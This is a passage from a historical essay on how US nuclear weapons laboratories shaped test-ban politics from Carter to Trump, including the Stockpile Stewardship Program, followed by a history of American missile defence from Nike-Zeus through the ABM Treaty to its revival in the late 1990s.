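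Batzel had told Congress that several stockpile problems had needed a test. The two claims could both be true, since several cases over three decades could still be rare. Batzel added that there would have been many more if the military had not usually replaced its warheads before they grew old, and past experience could not settle this. The letter also assumed that nobody would try to improve the weapons or make them cheaper to maintain, whereas Batzel assumed that somebody always would. Part of the disagreement was therefore about whether an organisation of inventive designers could leave its designs alone. Neither side could prove its case while testing continued, and the United States did not stop testing until 1992.

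Hugh DeWitt, a theorist who had worked at Livermore for 26 years, made the most sustained criticism from inside in a *Physics Today* article in August 1983. He quoted General William Hoover, who ran the weapons programme at the Department of Energy, the AEC's eventual successor. Hoover had jokingly described the programme to a House subcommittee as a corporation with about 35,000 employees and a "product line", and said that it needed about 15 per cent more research staff and more underground tests. DeWitt concluded that people whose livelihoods depended on nuclear weapons would resist politicians' attempts to curtail their work. Hoover's testimony is good evidence that the programme's leadership wanted it to grow, but not that anyone misrepresented the physics. DeWitt himself called his colleagues honest and said that many sincerely believed in deterrence.

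DeWitt's more interesting charge was that, in the twenty years since the 1963 treaty, the laboratories had produced designs so efficient and delicate that they no longer trusted anyone to manufacture them without tests. A complete ban had been official policy throughout, yet nobody had required weapons that could be kept in service under one. He thought the designers could produce sturdier models quickly if they had to. If he was right, the laboratories had made a ban harder to accept by doing their work well, even without lobbying. The military deserves some of the blame, though. Bradbury had complained in 1958 that Los Alamos used to tell the armed forces what bombs they could have and now took instructions from them, like a factory making whatever "the customer wants".

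DeWitt also suspected that the laboratories welcomed endless argument about Soviet cheating because it distracted people from the question of reliability. By 1983 that argument was about much smaller explosions. Two seismologists from outside the laboratories, Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, calculated that 15 monitoring stations on Soviet soil would detect any test larger than two or three kilotons. Livermore's Milo Nordyke replied that a large cavity could make a ten-kiloton explosion look like one of 0.2 kilotons. A hidden test of ten kilotons would still matter, but it was far smaller than the 300 kilotons of the earlier studies.

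Ray Kidder, another Livermore physicist, asked a University of California advisory committee to examine whether reliability required testing, but the university would not authorise the committee to do so. Because so much of the evidence was secret, a president had few people to consult who had never worked for the laboratories.

### What stopped Carter's treaty

Carter's talks with the Soviet Union and Britain began well. Late in 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made concessions on "peaceful" nuclear explosions for engineering projects, and his negotiators then accepted a treaty of indefinite length. Burr (2010), in *Government Officials Since Eisenhower Have Seen Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban as Vital*, traces what followed through declassified papers. By the spring of 1978 the Joint Chiefs and the laboratories openly questioned whether the stockpile would stay reliable, and Carter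 retreated to a five-year treaty in a directive dated 20 May, Brzezinski's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (1978). The laboratory directors, the Chiefs and James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, complained that Carter had left them out of the decision. They then got the proposed treaty cut to three years, with permission for small nuclear experiments.

In the summer Schlesinger took Agnew and Batzel to see Carter. DeWitt, who had an inside view, wrote that progress towards a treaty stopped after the visit. He quoted a 1981 interview in which Agnew said that they had "influenced Carter with facts" and so kept him from introducing a treaty he had planned. Both men thought the meeting was decisive, although they disagreed about almost everything else.

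Carter's later actions suggest that the laboratory directors had not persuaded him to abandon a test ban. In September 1978 he told Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, that he was inclined to go ahead with a three-year treaty and conclude it at the same time as SALT II, the agreement being negotiated to limit long-range missiles and bombers. In June 1979, shortly before signing SALT II, he gave Brezhnev a handwritten letter saying that the two countries must conclude a comprehensive test ban, with or without Britain, according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The directors may have helped to shorten the treaty, but Burr found no documents tracing the cut from five years to three, so we cannot tell how much of it was due to them and how much to Schlesinger or the Chiefs.

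The Chiefs already opposed a complete ban and did not need the directors to persuade them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that they told the Secretary of Defense in March 1977, more than a year before the meeting, that such a ban was not in the country's interest. They preferred a treaty that would still permit tests of three to five kilotons.

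Verification also remained a problem, although accounts differ on how serious it was. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of ACDA, told Carter in September 1978 that the Soviet Union was moving towards the American position on inspections. But the Office of the Historian says that the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections and that Britain objected to having several seismic stations on its soil.

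SALT II probably did more harm to the test ban than either. It needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Schlesinger and Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, both warned in September 1978 that a fight over testing could cost it votes. Brzezinski wanted to see whether the test-ban talks could be prolonged to avoid a clash. The laboratories' influence here was less direct. Schlesinger predicted a confrontation with Congress, where criticism from the Chiefs and the laboratory directors was likely to strengthen the opposition. A senator who disliked the treaty for other reasons could cite the directors, who were responsible for the warheads, and the White House had to allow for that before any hearing.

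In about June 1978 Vance tried to meet the laboratories' concerns by proposing a vigorous safeguards programme based on computer simulation and better quality control, with nuclear experiments limited to the force of a few pounds of explosive. The programme would have given the laboratories other work in place of tests, unlike Kennedy's safeguards, which had promised them more tests. It did not win them over, and Batzel said in September that the deterrent could not stay credible for long without testing.

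Without the laboratories' objections, Carter might have had a treaty ready to sign in 1978, since Soviet negotiators had already accepted an indefinite duration. He would still have faced the Chiefs and a sceptical Senate. The delay mattered because relations with Moscow were getting worse, and Carter had neither a test ban nor a ratified SALT II when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Herbert York, the former Livermore director who was by then Carter's test-ban negotiator, later said that after the invasion "all was lost".

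## How the laboratories came to accept an end to testing

The laboratories went on arguing for nuclear tests after Carter left office. In March 1987 six members of Congress asked Roger Batzel, who still ran Livermore, to let one of his physicists, Ray Kidder, study whether the stockpile needed nuclear tests. Batzel agreed, but he also had George Miller, his associate director for defence systems, write a separate report. Both reports were finished by October, and they reached opposite conclusions.

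### Two answers from Livermore

Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing*, wrote that a third of the weapon designs deployed since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve a problem, and that in three-quarters of those cases testing had also revealed it. Two recent warheads, the W68 and the W84, had exploded with less force than their designers predicted, and nobody could explain why. The W68 was a rebuilt weapon, so its result supported Batzel's 1977 warning about copying old designs. Miller and his co-authors conceded that inspection and rebuilding would work for a while without tests, but perhaps for as little as three to five years.

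Kidder reviewed the 14 designs that supporters of testing usually cited. In *Maintaining the US Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons during a Low-Threshold or Comprehensive Test Ban* (1987), he concluded that the existing weapons deserved high confidence and that technicians could rebuild them without test explosions.

Later evidence supports Kidder on one point. In its last decade of testing, the United States exploded about one stockpile weapon a year in "stockpile confidence tests". The National Academies reported in 2002 that all but two of these tests had used newly made weapons, and that any surprises came from design or manufacture. The tests therefore provided very little evidence about ageing. This evidence does less to answer Miller's worry about rebuilding, because a rebuilt warhead is also newly made.

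A University of California committee also examined the laboratories that year. Critics had accused the designers of trying to block a ban by making weapons that needed constant testing, a stronger version of Hugh DeWitt's complaint. According to Kiernan's *Weapons Researchers*, the committee found no evidence for this and called the weapons "remarkably robust". Miller and his co-authors cited the committee as confirming that reliability had historically required tests. The committee was not fully independent, because it had relied heavily on briefings from the designers and its university managed both laboratories. It also said that the laboratories could make sturdier warheads if the Pentagon gave endurance a high priority. The Pentagon had first listed endurance as a goal in 1982, without ranking it, whereas size and weight came second only to nuclear safety.

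Miller's report also called for measures to soften the effects of a ban: more nuclear tests beforehand, a large fusion research facility, better equipment for non-nuclear experiments and faster computers. It stressed that these could only slow the loss of expertise. Kidder thought a ban was workable, but he too wanted Congress to pay for preparations, and in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons during a test ban* he recommended a funded "Readiness Program". In March 1988 the director of Los Alamos, Siegfried Hecker, told a House subcommittee that the laboratories' responsibilities would grow under almost any arms control agreement. He still wanted testing, but the laboratories had now described in some detail the work they could do under a ban.

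### Fifteen proposed tests

The pressure to stop testing came from outside the laboratories. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted tests in August 1985 and extended the halt through 1986, until his military forced him to resume. After an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked radiation in 1989, public anger forced the main Soviet test site to close. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and Boris Yeltsin extended it after the Soviet Union collapsed. The collapse also removed much of the case for new American warheads.

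Congress responded with the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed in October 1992 as part of a spending bill. It suspended American tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 to fix specific safety or reliability problems. It required a complete halt by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped testing. A safety test had to be for adding a particular safety feature to an existing warhead. For a reliability test, the president had to certify that it was vital to national security.

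Von Hippel (2019), a Princeton physicist who opposed testing and took part in the discussions, describes them in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*. In the spring of 1993, the Department of Energy's staff asked the new secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve the full 15 tests, with six for each laboratory and three for Britain. To their astonishment, she said she wanted to know more and called a meeting. Miller presented Livermore's proposals, and Kidder, by then retired, came as a critic.

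The proposals did not fit the law well. The only new safety feature was a chemical explosive for submarine missile warheads that was less likely to go off in an accident. The Navy had already rejected it because it could make the warheads heavier and reduce the missiles' range. The laboratories did not appear to have specific concerns about any weapon's reliability. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had advised the government for decades, thought the administration should allow the tests for a political reason, which was that it would later need the laboratory directors' support to get a treaty through the Senate.

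O'Leary was not persuaded. Von Hippel recalls that Al Narath, who directed Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, then told her in effect that the laboratories could accept her view if they received as much money for not testing as for testing. This is one participant's memory, published 26 years later. Sandia designed the warheads' electronics, so a ban threatened it less directly than it threatened Los Alamos and Livermore. But the government did more or less what Narath suggested.

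The Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of State and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all disagreed with O'Leary. President Bill Clinton sided with her and extended the moratorium on 3 July 1993. He conceded that more tests would bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but thought the harm from encouraging other countries to test would be greater. The directors could have appealed to Congress, as their predecessors had in effect done under Carter, but they had little prospect of winning because large Democratic majorities there favoured a ban.

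Negotiators still had to settle whether a treaty would permit very small nuclear explosions, which the Pentagon and the laboratories had hoped to continue. In August 1995 Clinton chose "zero yield", a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. Like Kennedy in 1963, he attached safeguards. He promised to fund the laboratories and keep the ability to resume testing. He required the secretaries of defence and energy to certify the stockpile each year, with advice from the laboratory directors and the commander of the nuclear forces. If the secretaries could no longer certify a weapon vital to deterrence, he would be prepared to leave the treaty. He signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996.

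### Paying for not testing

The new work was called the Stockpile Stewardship Program. Its scientists inspect ageing warheads, simulate explosions on supercomputers, and check the simulations against experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The program was a side payment to the laboratories and, like the one Vance had proposed in 1978, gave them other work in place of tests.

When von Hippel joined the White House science office in September 1993, he found a National Security Council official enforcing a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Department of Energy's weapons programme, with instructions to give the laboratories great freedom in spending it. Each laboratory director named the facilities he considered essential to his support for a treaty. Los Alamos got a machine that takes X-ray films of test implosions, Sandia got a microsystems complex, and Livermore got the National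 Ignition Facility, in which 192 lasers compress tiny pellets of fusion fuel. These projects looked much like Miller's list of 1987. Some officials had thought the country no longer needed Livermore, and von Hippel calls the National Ignition Facility its "lifeline".

The harshest critics called the programme a "political payoff". *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says the government bought the laboratories' acquiescence by promising laboratories and plants $4.5 billion a year for ten years. The budget for weapons activities had fallen to $3.2 billion in 1995, and the request for 2000 was $4.53 billion, compared with a Cold War average of about $4 billion at 1999 prices. Three production plants in South Carolina, Missouri and Tennessee also joined the programme, which gave more legislators an interest in it. Supporters of the ban had a reason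 to overlook spending they thought wasteful. One Democratic Senate aide said that the budget for the laser facility and the Nevada test site should be zero, but that his senator would not endanger the treaty over it.

Spending has since far exceeded those figures, although stewardship is hard to separate from warhead production. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Delusions* (Markey, 2026) puts the cost of sustaining the warheads, including stewardship, at $25 billion a year. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the laboratories, has requested a record $32.8 billion for the whole agency for 2027, according to Legis1. Prices have only about doubled since 1999, and the number of operational weapons fell by about 80 per cent between the end of the Cold War and 2019. Von Hippel thinks it unfair to blame stewardship for all of the growth and attributes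 some of it to poor management at the NNSA.

The programme worked better than either its critics or Miller expected. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that stewardship had solved significant problems and that the United States could maintain a reliable stockpile without testing, though it also noted trouble keeping up buildings and staff. The lasers have now repeatedly achieved ignition, in which the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver, although critics had doubted they ever would.

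Still, nobody has exploded one of the maintained warheads to check that it works. The yearly certification depends on expert judgement, and most of the experts work for the laboratories. The critics complained that this gave the laboratories an unprecedented grip on nuclear policy. A laboratory director who reported that a weapon needed a test would put any president in a difficult position.

### The Senate in 1999

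Six days before the Senate voted on the treaty in October 1999, the directors told its Armed Services Committee that a well-funded stewardship programme had a good chance of keeping the weapons reliable, but they would not guarantee it. Paul Robinson, who had succeeded Narath at Sandia, was the most doubtful. He feared that other countries would secretly conduct small tests while the United States conducted none.

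The directors' caution helped the treaty's opponents, but it probably didn't decide the result. All the senators had heard the same evidence, yet 50 of the 54 Republicans and one independent voted against ratification, and no Democrat did. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, so at least 18 of those 51 opponents would have had to switch. Senator Jon Kyl had quietly secured commitments from fellow Republicans to vote no, and the majority leader, Trent Lott, kept the hearings and debate too short for supporters to rouse the public. Opponents also doubted that the treaty could be verified or would stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Drell had been right that the directors' support would matter in the Senate, but 15 more tests in 1993 would hardly have won over 18 Republicans.

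The moratorium outlasted the treaty's defeat. The last American nuclear test is still the one of 23 September 1992.

### A president asks for tests

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon, which he had renamed the Department of War, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy tests the weapons, and already does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clear this up. Defense One (2025) reported that Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, attacked the change as confusing.

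The administration had not settled the matter by March 2026, when a State Department official told senators that it was "still assessing" what a testing programme would look like (Defense Daily's *State Department Arms Control Chief*). That month Admiral Richard Correll, Trump's nominee to command the nuclear forces, endorsed the latest certification, which had found no need for warhead tests (Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026)).

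The public knows the laboratory directors' own position mainly through that certification. At a hearing on 13 May 2026, Reed said that they and the head of the NNSA had found every year for 25 years that there was no technical need to test, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy and National Nuclear Security* (2026). Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, said that the laboratories' leaders had certified the stockpile again that year, but that the president might want a test for "other reasons". Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, agreed and called testing a "multi-dimensional problem". The fullest report of these remarks is *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, by the Russian state agency TASS, and the American trade journalist Salem (2026) also reported their substance. The Arms Control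 Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* records that Williams said at his confirmation hearing in April 2025, before Trump's announcement, that he would not advise testing but that the decision was above his pay grade.

On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to help detect decoupled nuclear tests, in which an underground cavity muffles the blast. American officials say China carried out such a test in 2020, according to KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts*. If they are right, a president has a reason to test that is unrelated to the condition of American warheads.

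One of the most prominent recent calls for tests came in November 2026 from a contractor, Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril. He said that nobody knew how modern electronics would survive a nuclear explosion, because the models dated from a time when transistors were thousands of times larger (Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (2026)). Miller's report had also listed such effects among the reasons for testing, but certifying that a warhead works does not show how electronics would survive an explosion. The next day Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable and no plans for arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

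### What the money bought

The payment did not end testing on its own. Congress had passed the moratorium before the stewardship programme existed, and on von Hippel's account Narath named his price only after O'Leary had heard the case for tests and doubted it. The money probably did more to make the halt last. In any year since, a director could have reported that a warhead needed a test, but none has. That may be because the warheads are sound, as Kidder said they would be. But the programme also funded much of the research behind the directors' confidence, so the effect of the money is hard to separate from the soundness of the warheads.

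The critics were right that the payment also preserved the means of reversing the halt. A standing presidential directive requires the country to stay technically ready for a full-scale test. The laboratories still have weapon designers, and the NNSA is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once. It also wants to make 100 new plutonium pits, the cores of a warhead's fission stage, before Trump leaves office. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that the agency is cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that leading scientists say doesn't exist. A ban that closed a laboratory and dispersed its designers would have been harder to undo, but Clinton would have had to impose it over the objections of the laboratory directors as well as the Pentagon.

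So far, the people who run the preserved capacity have not demanded tests. The president did in 2025, and the laboratories' certification gave even his own appointees grounds for saying that the weapons did not need testing. But the certification does not give the directors a veto if he decides to test for Wright's "other reasons".

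## Missile defence from Nike-Zeus to Golden Dome

American engineers kept working on missile defence after their government had agreed to give up most of what the work was for, as they did with nuclear weapons. The Army began trying to build defences against ballistic missiles in the 1950s. The effort has had at least eight names, and presidents have directed it against the Soviet Union, China, North Korea and Iran. Missile defence looks like a good place to find evidence that a constituency can keep a technology alive whatever its purpose, although the United States agreed in 1972 to give up nearly all of its missile defences, and Congress voted in 1975 to close the only site the Army had finished.

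### Ten years of refusals

On 20 November 1957, less than two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the New York Times reported that the Army's chief of staff, General Maxwell Taylor, wanted to turn an anti-aircraft missile into a defence against ballistic missiles. He proposed to do it in three years for $6.7 billion. The next day the Times reported that the Air Force had sent the Joint Chiefs a document doubting the Army's system. *Advice and Dissent* (1974), a book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, says the Air Force announced a system of its own a few days later.

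The Army won the assignment. Its anti-ballistic missile (ABM), Nike-Zeus, would destroy an incoming warhead by setting off a nuclear explosion near it. Eisenhower barred production but told the Pentagon to look for something better, as TIME's *The ABM* recounts. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961, also refused to deploy Zeus. In 1963 he replaced it with Nike-X, which had radars that could track many objects at once and two kinds of interceptor. The long-range missile, later called Spartan, would attack warheads in space. The short-range Sprint would intercept any that got through, after air resistance had stripped away the lightweight decoys flying with them.

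The Army kept asking to deploy an ABM system. McNamara refused for three reasons, according to Spinardi (2010) in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*: the equipment would soon be obsolete, the same money would save more American lives if spent on civil defence and on helping American missiles get past Soviet defences, and the Soviet Union would respond to a shield by building more missiles. Congress typically voted money for a system, which the administration then left unspent. The Army therefore failed for ten years to get a deployment, despite having allies in Congress and a major contractor, Bell Laboratories.

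### McNamara's speech in San Francisco

On 18 September 1967 McNamara told a meeting of newspaper editors and publishers that a heavy missile defence would be futile, because the Soviet Union could fire more warheads, real or dummy, than the United States had interceptors. He then gave in and announced that the United States would build a light defence against China. In one of the clearest descriptions of the constituency problem by an official, he finished by warning that a nuclear weapon that works acquires a "mad momentum" and that people would press to expand the light system.

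Morton Halperin was working in the Pentagon at the time. He made the speech the subject of Halperin (1972), *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*. The opening chapter of his later book with Clapp and Kanter, *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), poses four questions:

- Why did President Johnson ask for deployment money in January 1967 but put off using it?
- Why did McNamara announce a deployment at the end of a speech against missile defence?
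- Why did he call it a defence against China when the Joint Chiefs and senior senators called it the start of a defence against the Soviet Union?
- Why did the Army design and deploy the system as if to protect cities from a large Soviet attack?

No single national purpose answers all four. They are easier to explain if several officials wanted different things and each got a part.

The Office of the Historian calls the Joint Chiefs the main promoters of the ABM. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* reports that they had again recommended covering the whole continental United States, with extra local defences for 25 cities. The Chiefs pointed to the Soviet Tallinn system, which American intelligence could not at first identify and which later turned out to be weak.

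Johnson delayed the decision in January because he wanted to try arms talks first. That summer the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on defences, and China tested its first hydrogen bomb. Johnson also feared that Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap". McNamara opposed deployment but would not break with the president over it, according to Krepon's *Hidden Agendas and Missile Defenses* (2009), which summarises Halperin's argument. Johnson got a deployment that McNamara could describe as small and directed at China. It was also one the Chiefs could enlarge, as Burr points out in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (2000).

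McNamara then lost control of the details, as he was preoccupied with Vietnam and soon left the Pentagon. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book (1974), this left the system with his deputy, Paul Nitze, and the head of research, John Foster. Both wanted to keep open the option of a large system. When the Army named the first ten areas for the new Sentinel system, eight were near major cities, although Spartan could reach about 400 miles and so did not need to be there.

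The Chiefs had kept the ABM on the agenda for years, but under Eisenhower and Kennedy this had not led to a deployment. It took an election and a visible Soviet system around Moscow to produce the decision to deploy in 1967. McNamara later wrote in *Long Road to Reykjavik* that his colleagues had assumed the Soviet Union would extend that system across the country, an assumption he called reasonable "but perhaps incorrect". People in Washington joked that Sentinel was really a defence against American Republicans. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* also favours domestic politics as the explanation for the choice of China as the target, over the national interest, bureaucratic politics and the military-industrial complex.

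### Bombs in the backyard

People in the cities that were due to get interceptors demanded that the Army take them away. Johnson's officials had instead expected residents of cities without interceptors to demand equal protection.

The Army wanted a site in Seattle that the city had been planning to turn into a park. Opposition near Chicago began in October 1968, when John Erskine, a physicist at the government's Argonne National Laboratory, read in his community newspaper that nuclear-armed missiles were coming to the suburbs. He and his colleagues studied the system for two weeks, then went to the press. Nearly 400 people came to a meeting in Westchester, Illinois, and all but about 25 raised their hands against the site.

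The Army moved its plans to Libertyville, a more conservative suburb, and sent Foster and the general in charge of Sentinel to reassure people there. The general said an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible. The Argonne physicists handed out a map of the sixty square miles such an explosion would flatten, and quoted a statement in the government's own weapons handbook that such an accident was always possible. Foster also admitted that Sentinel might grow into a defence against Soviet missiles.

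In January 1969 more than 2,000 people attended an Army briefing in Reading, Massachusetts. Patrick Friel, a former Army research official who was there, wrote to Foster the next morning that if this reaction was typical, Congress might well have to cancel the system. Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was getting 750 to 1,000 letters a week, nearly all of them hostile. Even Chet Holifield, the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee, who lived half a mile from one of the proposed sites, expressed doubts.

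Most weapons programmes have concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, but the Army had placed much of the burden of this one on people living near its missile bases. They had far more at stake than a taxpayer paying $30, and they lived close enough together to meet in a school hall. Primack and von Hippel sympathised with the protesting scientists and may give them too much credit, but a Defense Department analysis of newspaper editorials also found that opinion turned when the Chicago protests began. The physicists mostly cared more about the arms race than about accidents, which they admitted were unlikely.

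Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, halted Sentinel in February 1969. On 14 March Nixon announced a replacement, Safeguard, which used much the same equipment for a different purpose. Its first two sites, in Montana and North Dakota, would protect Minuteman missiles in their silos from a Soviet first strike. Up to ten more might follow, partly to give the whole country some protection from China. Moving the sites away from the suburbs ended the dispute with residents there, but by then missile defence had become a national issue. Nixon's adviser Bryce Harlow estimated that even the modified plan would lose in the Senate, 58 to 42.

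The administration asked Congress to approve only the two missile-field sites for now. Laird argued that building them was the way to find out whether the system worked. Nixon lobbied senators personally and went on television. His aide Patrick Buchanan suggested releasing secret intelligence on Soviet and Chinese forces at a time that would embarrass Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading opponent. Henry Kissinger sent Harlow the names of scientists who probably favoured the ABM, under the heading "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM".

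But the Pentagon no longer had a monopoly on expert advice. From 6 March, outside scientists testified to several committees, and many of these scientists opposed Safeguard. The opponents included every former presidential science adviser and men who had run the Pentagon's missile defence research. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew cast the vote that saved the programme.

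Spinardi, who worked from Nixon's files, describes a White House campaign in which contractors hardly figure. A president's papers mostly cover the president's own actions, so they may understate what companies did. But in later statistical studies of the ABM votes, senators' ideology also carried more weight than defence contracts.

### The treaty and the closed site

By 1970 some of Safeguard's builders thought it was a poor design. In April, Bell Laboratories told the administration that the system would meet its technical specifications but contribute very little militarily. Each site relied on a single large missile-guidance radar taken over from Sentinel, so an attacker could disable the site by destroying that radar. In one Army analysis, the first two sites saved only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack.

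The Army's doubts were partly self-interested. When Sentinel began, the government separated long-term research from deployment and gave the research to a new Advanced Ballistic Missile Defense Agency, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Sentinel-Safeguard* (1973). That agency had a different scheme for protecting silos, with smaller and cheaper radars, and promoted it by criticising Safeguard. Its engineers would therefore still have work if Safeguard were cancelled. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the national telephone company, had plenty of other business and told the government that it wanted no more ABM contracts.

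Nixon also asked Congress for too much. After promising to test the idea at two sites, he asked within a year for a third and for preliminary work on five more. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which usually favoured new weapons, refused the four sites meant mainly to defend the population against China. The full Senate narrowly approved two more missile-field sites after a White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram in which the chief American arms negotiator said that the talks with the Soviet Union depended on them. In 1971 the committee refused a site for Washington.

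Those talks had begun in November 1969. The following April the American delegation offered to limit each side to defending its capital, and the Soviet negotiators promptly accepted. The offer was awkward for the United States, which had no system around Washington, while the Soviet Union already had one around Moscow. Kissinger complained in January 1971 that his government was justifying to Congress a missile defence "which won't work" while negotiating for a different one it did not want.

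The two governments signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. It allowed each side two ABM sites, one near its capital and one at a missile field, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. Laird told Congress that he had accepted the treaty because three and a half years of trying had convinced him that Congress would never authorise the full Safeguard system.

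The Army declared the Safeguard site in North Dakota fully operational on 28 September 1975. Four days later the House voted to shut it down, and the Senate followed in November. The Pentagon had already told Congress that a Soviet attack could overwhelm the site, and that it planned to run the site at full capacity for only a year. President Ford's administration still wanted to keep it. Burr calls the shutdown the first time Congress independently ended a nuclear weapons programme. Safeguard had cost more than $30 billion at 2010 prices.

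Some local people had an interest in the site, which brought a construction boom to the nearby town of Langdon. But one resident compared the town to a 180-pound man who wakes up weighing 250, according to an account on the website SRMSC. Congress did let the site's long-range radar keep running, and it provided warning for decades.

The ABM Treaty is strong evidence against the simple claim that big programmes become unstoppable. In 1969 Adam Yarmolinsky, an opponent of the ABM, warned that starting production would "unleash powerful forces" for expansion. Production did not have that effect, even after almost twenty years of development. The treaty is weaker evidence against a more careful version of the claim, because Safeguard's defenders were unusually half-hearted. The main contractor wanted to leave, and the Army had other work for its researchers. Only a few sites had been approved,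 so most states had little to lose.

Building Safeguard may have helped to bring about the treaty. Nixon said afterwards that he wanted it as a bargaining chip, and the Soviet Union had little reason to accept limits unless the United States might otherwise build a missile defence. Spinardi found no conclusive evidence of what Nixon intended in 1969. He doubts that trading the system away was the only aim, since Nixon kept pushing to defend the population after that goal had become a liability in Congress.

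### Research under the treaty, and Reykjavik

The treaty permitted laboratory research and let each side test fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges. It banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. The Army could therefore keep improving ground-based interceptors, and did so from Huntsville, Alabama, its centre for missile work since Nike-Zeus. In June 1984 one of its interceptors destroyed a dummy warhead over the Pacific by hitting it directly, without explosives. The treaty had halted deployment, but the Army still had the people who knew how to build the next system.

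The next big programme began with President Ronald Reagan, who called on 23 March 1983 for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. This became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Lakoff and York (1989), in their history of the project, concluded that Reagan had launched it on political rather than scientific judgement and had deliberately bypassed the usual process. York, a former Livermore director who had negotiated Carter's test ban, was hardly neutral, but much of the Pentagon learned of the speech only days beforehand, which supports their conclusion. Edward Teller had urged Reagan to pursue missile defence, so one weapons scientist did have some influence.

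SDI soon acquired its own constituency, and Congress gave the programme about $30 billion over ten years. SDI's supporters disagreed about what to build. *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence* (Spinardi, 2009) calls the two camps the "Star Warriors" and the "Huntsville Mafia". Broadly, the first wanted weapons in space and the second wanted interceptors on the ground.

Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve the two sides' long-range nuclear weapons, and by the end they were discussing whether to abolish all nuclear weapons. In return, Gorbachev wanted both countries to keep to the ABM Treaty and confine work on space weapons to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan was willing to keep to the treaty for ten years but rejected the laboratory limit. His administration had argued since 1985 that the treaty allowed testing of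 space weapons based on new technologies. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, advised him that a laboratory limit would kill SDI. The summit ended without an agreement.

Companies and laboratories with SDI contracts stood to lose from Gorbachev's terms, but nothing suggests that they decided the outcome. Reagan had promised the public a shield and believed in it. He also offered to share it with the Soviet Union, which no contractor would have wanted. Perle had opposed arms control agreements for years. The programme, which Reagan had started three years earlier, mattered because it gave him something to protect.

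SDI, which never deployed a weapon, delayed arms control for less time than many people feared at Reykjavik. In 1987 Congress barred tests that went beyond the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. The same year Gorbachev, whose own arms industry had plans for answering SDI, stopped making limits on SDI a condition of an agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed that agreement in December.

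### How the treaty ended

In 1993 President Clinton's Secretary of Defense, Les Aspin, declared the Star Wars debate over and renamed SDI's agency the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Enduring Questions on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1996). The administration moved money from a national shield to systems such as Patriot, which protect troops on a battlefield. National missile defence "died in 1993", according to Musgrave's *The Strange Rebirth of Missile Defense*, but ten years later President George W. Bush was building it.

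Republicans revived missile defence for political as well as strategic reasons. They promised a national system in their 1994 campaign manifesto, the Contract with America, and won control of Congress. In July 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, then out of government, reported that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The last stage failed, but the launch made the commission's warning seem justified. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a bill to deploy a national defence as soon as the technology allowed. Clinton signed it but in September 2000 left the decision to deploy to his successor.

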